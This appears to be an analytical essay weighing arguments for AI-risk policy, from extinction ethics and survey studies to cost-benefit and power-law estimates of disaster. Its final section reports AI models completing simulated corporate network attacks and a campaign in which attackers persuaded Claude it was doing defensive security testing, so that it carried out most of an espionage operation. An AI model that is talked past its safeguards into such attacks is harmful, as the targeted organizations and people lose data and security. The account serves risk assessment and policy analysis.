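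Concern for people alive today can also justify work to prevent extinction. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all, because such events could kill billions of people now alive. The usual existential argument combines a moral claim, that the future is overwhelmingly valuable, with a factual claim, that AI could end it. People can accept either claim without the other, and the intermediate case requires neither.

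### How people judge Parfit's comparison

Parfit was right about what most people would say. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of his comparison on 1,251 people in Britain. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the middle death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dead worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. In the control group, only 23% of them found extinction "uniquely bad", meaning that they chose the second difference.

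Four other groups read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans. The percentages show how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad:

| Version | What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | It kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% |
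| Sterilization | It leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| Salience | As in the control, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia | Unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future, better than today in every way | 77% | 67% |

All the changes from the control were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the United States, which narrowly missed significance. Among 196 Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions, the figures were 37% for the control and 77% for utopia.

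Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilization scenarios weaken the focus on immediate death and suffering, while the reminder draws attention to those consequences. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, and the researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people toward Parfit's view. That is possible, but people who do well on the test may differ from others in many ways. Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans who gave the expected ranking still disagreed with Parfit.

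The utopia version tells participants that the future will be long and wonderful, so its result shows what people conclude from those premises but gives little evidence of whether they believe them. A separate sample of 183 Americans was asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.5 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. The same people expected the future to be about as good as the present. The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, which was a third of the Oxford control group. Of all the students in that group, 24% found extinction uniquely bad.

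People who name reducing existential risk as their most important cause answer very differently from the general public. The researchers recruited 71 of them, mainly through a newsletter and online groups connected with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. In the control version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is small, but the difference is very large.

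The team ran the American and Oxford replications itself. In a later project, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), including one researcher from that team, asked how much priority preventing extinction deserves. They did not repeat Parfit's comparison. About two-thirds of American participants and 70% of Chinese participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

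Americans in the first sample gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, but the median probability they said would make preventing it the top priority was 30%. Coleman and colleagues then gave some participants in a further study 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, the method Bostrom uses in his arithmetic. The training did not change the priority participants gave extinction, but it lowered their estimates of its probability, with a median of 5% compared with 12% in the untrained group.

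These results can't show whether Parfit was right, because most people might be morally mistaken. But they suggest that leaving out his comparison would barely weaken an argument meant for the general public, since most people already think first of the victims.

### The overshooting objection

Shulman and Thornley object that the argument from future lives would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. On Bostrom's most conservative figure, for example, it would be worth killing 50 million people to lower existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, because the expected gain is 100 million lives. The arithmetic alone sets no limit on such sacrifices, though Bostrom does not recommend them, and his caveat about other moral ends leaves room to refuse them.

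Shulman and Thornley's own examples are less gruesome. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small existential risks. It could build underground colonies, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train the residents to rebuild civilization. To pay for such projects, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject any government that tried this, so a democracy cannot use the argument to guide its policy.

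They also think that the extreme policy would achieve little more than one based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures already pass that test and further ones partly duplicate their effects. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the chance of an outbreak, and an early-warning system might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

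The main exception is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. It would save few people alive today, so it scores poorly when only their interests are counted, but it might save humanity's future. Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern.

Toby Ord rejects the overshooting objection. He argues that ending humanity is especially bad on many moral views, not only on the usual form of *longtermism*, the view that improving humanity's long-run future is a key moral priority. For example, someone might see humanity as a partnership that has lasted some 10,000 generations and believe that no generation should be the one to end it, a belief that doesn't require unlimited sacrifice.

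Ord argues that equal concern for future people doesn't require governments to force unlimited sacrifices on people today. Most people believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or place of birth, yet they still accept limits on what a government may force some people to give up for others. His own proposal is fairly modest. He would raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold from less than 0.001% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

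Shulman and Thornley said they had meant only the best-known longtermist argument, which multiplies a huge expected population by the value of each life. Other arguments might not justify excessive spending, but a government can't use them to decide how much risk reduction to demand for each billion dollars. This is a fair answer, because a duty to continue the chain of generations doesn't determine how much to spend on it. But Ord's point shows a drawback of setting extinction aside. Someone who rejects Bostrom's arithmetic may still think that ending humanity would be a special wrong, and the intermediate case doesn't address that concern.

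### Does the intermediate case hide the main worry?

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who does fear extinction, recommends simplifying the case in a different way, by keeping extinction and dropping the philosophy. His *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) bases the pitch for effective altruism on the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda is skeptical of the moral theories behind much of longtermism and gives less weight to people in the distant future, but he works on AI safety anyway because he thinks the two probabilities are enough.

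Nanda argues that each additional claim gives a listener another chance to disagree. That reasoning may also favor dropping the claim about extinction, since it is easier to believe that AI could help kill a million people than that it could kill everyone. He acknowledges that the case is much stronger for a disaster that kills almost everyone, or for a collapse that may not be permanent, than for extinction, and he says the distinction matters less to him than to a longtermist.

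But a pitch also affects what people do next. Someone persuaded by the danger of fraud may work on email filters, while someone persuaded by the danger of extinction may study how to keep advanced AI systems under control. In a discussion of his post, Nanda guessed that work on near-term problems in AI systems also helps with long-term safety, though perhaps 3 to 30 times less efficiently. If he is right, people recruited through lesser harms could still help prevent extinction, but they could make far less progress than if they had worked on it directly.

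In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of extinction from AI, makes the harsher accusation that many people who understand the danger are too cowardly to say what they believe. He calls this kind of communication "useless at best", because it draws attention away from the real problems, and "harmful at worst", because listeners sense that something is wrong. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, starting in as little as three years.

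Soares draws the same lesson from SB 1047, the vetoed bill that preceded California's SB 53. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger regulation. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the episode fits both explanations. The milder SB 53 later passed, which supports the drafter's view of what can become law. But Soares wanted a law that could prevent extinction, and the passage of a transparency law doesn't show that saying less about extinction would have achieved that.

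Soares's other evidence comes from the advance comments he and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought on their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment. MIRI's account gives some reason to think that blunt warnings can win over influential people, but it doesn't compare them with milder warnings to the same people.

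The accusation of cowardice applies to someone who expects AI to kill everyone but talks about phishing because it sounds more respectable, not to Carlini, who writes openly about both, or to someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction and worries about fraud and epidemics for their own sake. The complaint about misdirected effort is harder to answer. If extinction is likely, incident reports and better email filters are far too weak a response, and a public convinced only of the lesser harms may be satisfied with them. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely should say so, but they then have to defend that probability, which the intermediate case was designed to avoid.

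### Lasting losses are different from recoverable disasters

Even people who accept the value of future lives disagree about whether preventing extinction should come first. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), argue that maxipok makes sense only under an assumption they call *Dichotomy*. Under Dichotomy, possible futures fall into two clusters, the very good and the nearly worthless, and nothing people do can produce a future in between. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a shorter statement of the argument, explains that only making the good cluster more probable would then matter.

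MacAskill and Assadi think Dichotomy is probably false. Different groups might divide up the resources of space, for example, with some using their share well and others badly, so the future as a whole could have almost any value. They illustrate the danger of ignoring this with a case in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its lasting authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

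If the future without a world government is worth 100 provided humanity survives, its expected value is 99. With the world government, survival is certain but the future is worth only 95. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts:

- *existential impact*, the change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future that would have followed;
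- *trajectory impact*, the change in the value of that future multiplied by the new probability of reaching it.

Here the existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5, so the world government is the worse choice. Someone following Maxipok would still choose it, because the rule counts only existential impact.

They would therefore give more attention to moments when values, institutions or shares of power might become permanent. One such moment could be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Their suggestions include keeping any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, requiring governments to renew major treaties periodically, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space.

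Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reaches a similar view in *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a guest essay for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The blogger observes that nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognizing them, and expects future societies to do the same with far greater power. People might, for instance, spread factory farming to other planets or mistreat vast numbers of conscious computer programs. A small group might also use AI to seize power. The blogger considers extinction a serious risk but concludes that moral errors threaten more of the future's expected value.

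The losses that matter most in both essays are permanent or very long-lasting. The essays therefore support the intermediate case less than they may seem to, even though neither treats extinction as the only outcome worth worrying about. On Bostrom's most conservative figure, a permanent 5% loss is equivalent to 500 trillion lives, and an outbreak that killed two million people would be negligible beside it. The essays' priorities depend on the value of a long future, which the intermediate case leaves out, so a person with no interest in future generations would have little reason to accept them.

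A permanent 5% loss is also neither an existential catastrophe nor an intermediate disaster, because it doesn't destroy humanity's potential but humanity never recovers what it lost. The two kinds of concern overlap when an AI-assisted seizure of power threatens to become permanent, because a dictator's first victims would be people alive at the time. Someone who cares only about those people could support many of the same safeguards, as long as the expected harm to them from the safeguards didn't exceed the expected harm from the dictatorship.

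## How large the expected harm has to be

Officials usually set rules for cars, drinking water and medicines using *cost-benefit analysis*. They put a price on the expected harm a measure would prevent and check whether the measure costs less. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to catastrophes.

### A 1% chance of death per decade

Shulman and Thornley start with three of Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Ord gets the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe if it arrives.

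If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone is equally at risk, a person has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happens, which makes the overall risk of dying in one at least 1.03% per decade. Some Americans will die of something else first, so the average American's risk is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

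They then list measures that would reduce the danger, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

- A reduction of 0.1 points, multiplied by 5/9 and by 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
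- At $7 million per life, the low end of an official US range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though most of these assumptions are deliberately unfavorable. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

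The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000, which they call a low bar. On the unfavorable assumptions, the measures break even at about one world in 1,600. They would therefore still pass the test if the true reduction were a third smaller than estimated, but would fail if it were half the estimate.

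### The missing probabilities

None of this depends on the value of future people. But the AI figure is an estimate of *existential* risk, so a person who doubts that AI could destroy humanity's future has no reason to accept it. Without AI, the other two risks come to about 8% a century, and an American's chance of dying from them is a little under half a percent per decade.

Ord's 10% figure also doesn't quite measure what Shulman and Thornley need. It is too high for their purpose because it includes permanent dictatorships that kill few people, and too low because it omits AI disasters that kill 5 billion people but allow recovery.

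The spending also has little to do with AI. Shulman and Thornley's itemized costs add up to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for defense against pandemics, $10 billion for nuclear risks and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. AI accounts for more than half of the risk but only about 3% of the budget. They don't divide the 0.1 points among the measures, so their result is mostly an argument for biodefense and could hold even if AI posed no danger.

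A footnote in their paper makes an argument closer to the one required for the intermediate case. One estimate put the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Lowering that risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures on their list would cost less. This argument uses a rough historical frequency instead of a forecast of an unprecedented event, though the frequency is based on very few pandemics.

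An argument about AI could use the same method if someone knew how much AI added to the frequency of such disasters. If, for illustration, AI raised the yearly chance of a COVID-sized pandemic from 1% to 1.1%, the added expected cost would be $16 billion a year. The $16 trillion cost of such a pandemic comes from experience, but the 0.1-point increase is invented. No estimate of existential risk can supply that figure, so a case based on lesser disasters needs its own probabilities.

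### The value of a statistical life

The price per life in these calculations is the *value of a statistical life*. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains it with the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to reduce their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die that year, so the value of one statistical life is $10 million. This is different from what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

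Economists can ask people how much they would pay to reduce a risk, or they can infer it from what people do. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a value of $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Department of Health and Human Services uses a central estimate of $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*).

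A government can also decline to make this calculation. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* recounts that the White House budget office finished updating its guidance on cost-benefit analysis in November 2023, and that the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a report from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, criticizes the agency for no longer putting a dollar value on the benefits of its air pollution rules. These disputes make it harder to predict what an agency will do with a calculation about AI. They don't affect the appeal to consistency, since a department that values preventing a road death at $14.2 million would need a special reason to use a lower figure for a death from an AI-assisted attack.

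### A disaster with 100,000 deaths

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000 Americans. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, the same as if a disaster at the bottom of the working range happened every year without fail. At $14.2 million per death, it comes to $1.42 billion a year. A measure that halved the risk would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, so it would be worth up to $710 million a year. If the true probability is ten times higher or lower, the break-even cost changes by the same factor:

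| Yearly chance of 100,000 deaths | Expected deaths per year | Price of the expected deaths | Break-even yearly cost of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $14.2 billion | $7.1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $1.42 billion | $710 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $142 million | $71 million |

The price of a life matters much less than the probability. Using Kearsley's low and high estimates of that price changes the $710 million in the middle row to $330 million or $1.08 billion, a spread of about three to one. Changing the probability from the top row's to the bottom row's gives a spread of a hundred to one.

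Whether to prevent a hundred expected deaths a year depends on what preventing them would cost, even in a country where about 41,000 people die on the roads annually. A highway department doesn't refuse to fix a deadly junction just because most road deaths happen elsewhere.

The same arithmetic applies to Shulman and Thornley's AI budget of up to $1 billion a year. At $14.2 million per death, spending the full amount would have to prevent about 70 expected American deaths a year to pay for itself. Halving a 1-in-700 yearly chance of 100,000 American deaths would be enough, and so would preventing $1 billion of fraud a year. The spending might not achieve either result, but readers can assess whether it would without taking a view on extinction.

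The example assumes that every victim is American. If the 100,000 deaths were spread evenly over the world, only about 4% of the victims would be American, and a US government that counted only its own citizens would pay no more than about $29 million to halve the middle risk. This is one reason for countries to share the cost. The example also counts only deaths, and other losses can be large. The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19 assumed 625,000 American deaths, or nearly $26 million per death.

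### Which sizes of disaster matter most

A disaster with 100,000 deaths is only one point on a scale that runs from 100 deaths to billions. The expected harm over the whole scale depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses a *power law*, which seems to describe many kinds of disaster over a wide range of sizes. The chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level x is

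P(S > x) = k · x^(−α)

where k is a constant and α, the exponent, measures how quickly large disasters become rare. If α is 1, a disaster with more than 10,000 deaths is a tenth as likely as one with more than 1,000. If α is 2, it is a hundredth as likely.

If we divide the scale into tenfold bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 deaths and 10,000 to 100,000, a disaster in one band is 10^(−α) times as likely as one in the band below, but on average it kills ten times as many people. The higher band's expected deaths are therefore 10 × 10^(−α), or 10^(1−α), times those of the band below. At α = 1, all bands contribute equally. At α = 1.5, each band contributes about a third as much as the one below, and at α = 0.5, about three times as much.

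The next table applies this to the six bands between 100 and 100 million deaths, grouped in pairs. The percentages are shares of the expected deaths in that range.

| Exponent α | 100 to 10,000 deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.5 up to 100,000 deaths, 1.5 above | 7% | 71% | 22% |

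If a single exponent α holds across the whole scale, mid-sized disasters never contribute the most to expected harm. At α = 1, they contribute as much as the smallest or the largest. They contribute the most only if α is below 1 for smaller disasters and above 1 for larger ones. This would happen if a harm spread easily at first but then met a barrier, for example if a computer worm infected the machines running one widely used program and then had no more to infect.

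The largest interstate wars account for most of the deaths in such wars. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 1.53, using a formula from *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) for the relative frequency of wars of size x. The exponent used here, α, describes the frequency of wars *larger than* x and is lower by one, at 0.53. Mistaking 1.53 for α would suggest that small wars account for most of the deaths. The estimate rests on the 51 wars between 1823 and 2003 that each had at least 7,061 battle deaths.

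*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post that combines lists of wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters, covers the largest events. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which puts the chance of such an event at about 2% a year. Events that kill 10% are about a tenth as frequent, which makes α about 1. This exponent predicts a 20% chance each year of an event that kills 0.1%, but the recorded rate is 8%. The exponent may not hold for smaller events, or historians may have missed many of them.

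Hanson collects exponents for several other types of disaster:

| Type of disaster | α for deaths | Expected deaths in each tenfold band, relative to the band below |
|---|---|---|
| Measles and whooping cough epidemics (Hanson) | 0.26 | 5.5 times |
| Wars (Hanson) | 0.41 | 3.9 times |
| Interstate wars (Clauset and colleagues) | 0.53 | 3.0 times |
| Hurricanes (Hanson) | 0.58 | 2.6 times |
| Events that killed over 1% of humanity (*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*) | About 1 | Equal |
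| Floods (Hanson) | 1.35 | 0.45 times |
| Terrorist attacks (Hanson) | 1.4 | 0.40 times |

The exponents depend on how each kind of disaster grows, so resemblance to AI is not enough reason to choose a row. Clauset and colleagues studied how battle deaths change from one year of a war to the next. In civil wars, a tenfold or even hundredfold increase was about as likely as an equally large decrease, but the largest civil wars tended to become less intense, which limited their final size. Interstate wars carried a persistent risk of further escalation. If two kinds of war can differ in this way, an exponent for war is weak evidence about cyberattacks.

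AI could also contribute to several kinds of harm that grow differently. Each fraud has its own victims, so the sizes of frauds might follow a high exponent. An engineered disease spreads from person to person, so its outbreaks might follow a low one, as measles outbreaks do. When both kinds of harm occur, the kind with the lower exponent accounts for nearly all of the disasters above some size. Anyone who relied on an exponent fitted to thousands of frauds would therefore badly underestimate the danger from an outbreak. Hanson warns that an exponent is known only for the sizes in the data, and that other curves may also fit.

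If the exponent α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest disasters, even if future generations count for nothing, which makes it harder to justify leaving those disasters out of the discussion. Hanson calculates that someone who cared only about the number of people killed would then worry most about events that kill roughly half of humanity. But a larger danger doesn't reduce the value of preventing a smaller one. If halving the risk of a disaster that kills 100,000 people is worth $710 million a year, it is still worth that much however great the expected harm from disasters that kill 4 billion.

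### When a guess is good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that probabilities of AI risk are personal judgments applies to every row of the break-even table. However, a cost-benefit test requires only a judgment about whether the probability is above or below the break-even point.

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and halves the risk of a 100,000-death disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above about 1 in 7,100. Someone who thinks the chance is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50 can support the measure without choosing a number. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, the break-even point is about 1 in 355, which is inside that person's range, so they can't use the test to decide. The complaint is then correct, and the sensible next step is probably research to narrow the range.

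The claim that the measure halves the risk is also a guess. If it lowers the risk by only 5%, the $100 million measure breaks even when the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 710. A tenfold error about the measure's effect matters as much as a tenfold error about the chance of a disaster, though advocates tend to argue about the latter.

A critic might add that an advocate can always invent a probability just large enough to justify a favorite policy, but the harm this can do is limited when the disaster is recoverable. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, 100,000 deaths come to $1.42 trillion, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of the disaster justifies spending at most $1.42 million a year. In Bostrom's arithmetic, an equally small chance of existential catastrophe could justify almost any sacrifice.

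The historical rate of catastrophes can also constrain the guesses. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that a technology's novelty alone should not move a forecast far above that rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has yet killed 1% of humanity. A better reason to raise the estimate is that a technology shares features with past causes of catastrophe. AI systems can copy themselves as pathogens do, they can be trained to coordinate as armies do, and they might cause the kind of unrest that has preceded famines and wars. These resemblances don't determine how far above the historical rate the estimate should be.

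### What precaution gives up

The full cost of a measure includes its *opportunity cost*, which is whatever people could have had without it. Shulman and Thornley, arguing against extreme policies based on the value of future generations, observe that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people of better consumer goods and cures for diseases. Their own $400 billion includes no such losses, because it would pay for things like vaccines, monitoring and research, which do not hold back AI. Their favorable result is therefore not evidence that a restriction on AI would pass the same test.

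Suppose, again for illustration, that AI brings Americans $100 billion of benefits a year, and that a restriction sacrifices 3% of them while halving the risk of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people. The restriction costs $3 billion a year. It is worth having if the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 100, but not if the chance is 1 in 1,000. A restriction can also lead to deaths by delaying medical discoveries. At 1 in 1,000, this one would prevent 50 expected deaths a year, so if it delayed a discovery that would have saved 60 lives a year, it would do more harm than good even if it cost no money.

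This is a serious problem for broad restrictions but a minor one for many other measures. Monitoring wastewater or filtering email gives up almost none of AI's benefits. If a new model is delayed by three months, users lose three months of its improvements over the previous model, which are usually worth much less than AI as a whole.

Forecasts of AI's benefits are also guesses, so a critic who dismisses the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic as speculation can't count an AI-discovered cure for cancer at full value. The calculation should include both the harm and the benefit, each multiplied by its probability.

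### Many catastrophes, one budget

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society may do best not to prevent some catastrophes, even when preventing each one, considered separately, is worth its cost.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them, and each would cut consumption by half. To prevent either one, people must give up 35% of their consumption both now and at that date. They would be willing to give up 40%, so preventing either one is worthwhile on its own. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Welfare is −5 if they prevent neither, −4.62 if they prevent one and −4.73 if they prevent both, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one. The first sacrifice leaves people much poorer, and giving up another 35% of what remains would lower their welfare by more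 than preventing the second catastrophe would raise it.

They also consider seven potential catastrophes, using rough numbers they call speculative: a major epidemic, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing each one would permanently cost between 1% and 4% of all consumption, and each would be worth preventing on its own. Yet under one assumption about how strongly people dislike risk, society should prevent all of them except climate change and earthquakes. If people dislike risk more, society should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Tackling the dangers in order of urgency doesn't always give the best combination.

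AI is not among the seven, but the argument would apply to it if the remedy were expensive enough. Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule that a government should do whatever is worth more than it costs, provided the projects are few and small compared with the economy. A measure costing $710 million a year is clearly that small in an economy of about $30 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's whole list costs about $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1% of the economy, though a government that adopted hundreds of such lists would have to consider them together.

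Considering dangers together can also strengthen the case for a measure. Martin and Pindyck allow for a policy that works against both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, and they would count both benefits against a single cost. Wastewater monitoring could detect an outbreak whether it came from an animal market, a laboratory accident or an attacker with an AI assistant, so AI risk doesn't have to justify the whole expense. A permanent brake on AI that cost 3% of national income, however, would have to compete with protection against epidemics and climate change for what people can afford to give up.

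## Sudden large-scale harms: cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled agents

Whether a measure against AI-assisted disasters is worth its cost depends partly on how much AI adds to dangers that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to investigate this *marginal risk*. They wrote about the misuse of AI models that anyone can download, but their six steps suit most kinds of misuse:

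1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without AI.
3. List the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that AI adds harm that those defenses would not stop.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

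They checked seven earlier studies of AI misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show on its own that AI has increased it.

In one worked example, Kapoor and colleagues considered hackers who use AI to find flaws in software. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk from downloadable models to be low, because hackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with such models. They said this judgment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. By late 2026, that last assumption looked much less likely to hold.

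### Severe damage without AI

NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, happened before modern AI could have helped the attackers. In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread by itself far beyond Ukraine and wrecked computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and many other firms. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, $10 billion is the ceiling of level 4, "severe".

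On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, so this was also a level 4 disaster.

Ordinary software can already do this, so a critic can fairly ask what AI changes. Both disasters became so large because one piece of code reached many machines, whereas most of the AI-assisted attacks described below broke into organizations one at a time. To match NotPetya, attackers would have to find a flaw in something that many organizations share or carry out a very large number of separate break-ins, and AI could plausibly help with either.

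### From simulated attacks to real ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out a complete cyberattack without human help. Its main test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step break-in to a corporate network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such simulations by a new Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that the model was the first to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

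In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the improvement from three to six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so two companies' models had now completed an attack that no model could finish before April.

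The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the test can't show whether Claude Mythos would have got past them. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the model can't reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers persuaded Anthropic's model Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work itself, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including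 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful.

A state could have hired people to do the same work, so the clearest effect of AI here was to save labor. That saving matters more to attackers who could not afford a team. In a campaign that the security company Acronis discovered in 2026, a single operator used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. (An *agent* is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps, using other software.) Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the operator took medical and personal data from emergency services and universities, and about 206,800 residential phone records from Mexico. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes another lone hacker who broke into the websites of more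 than 100 companies.

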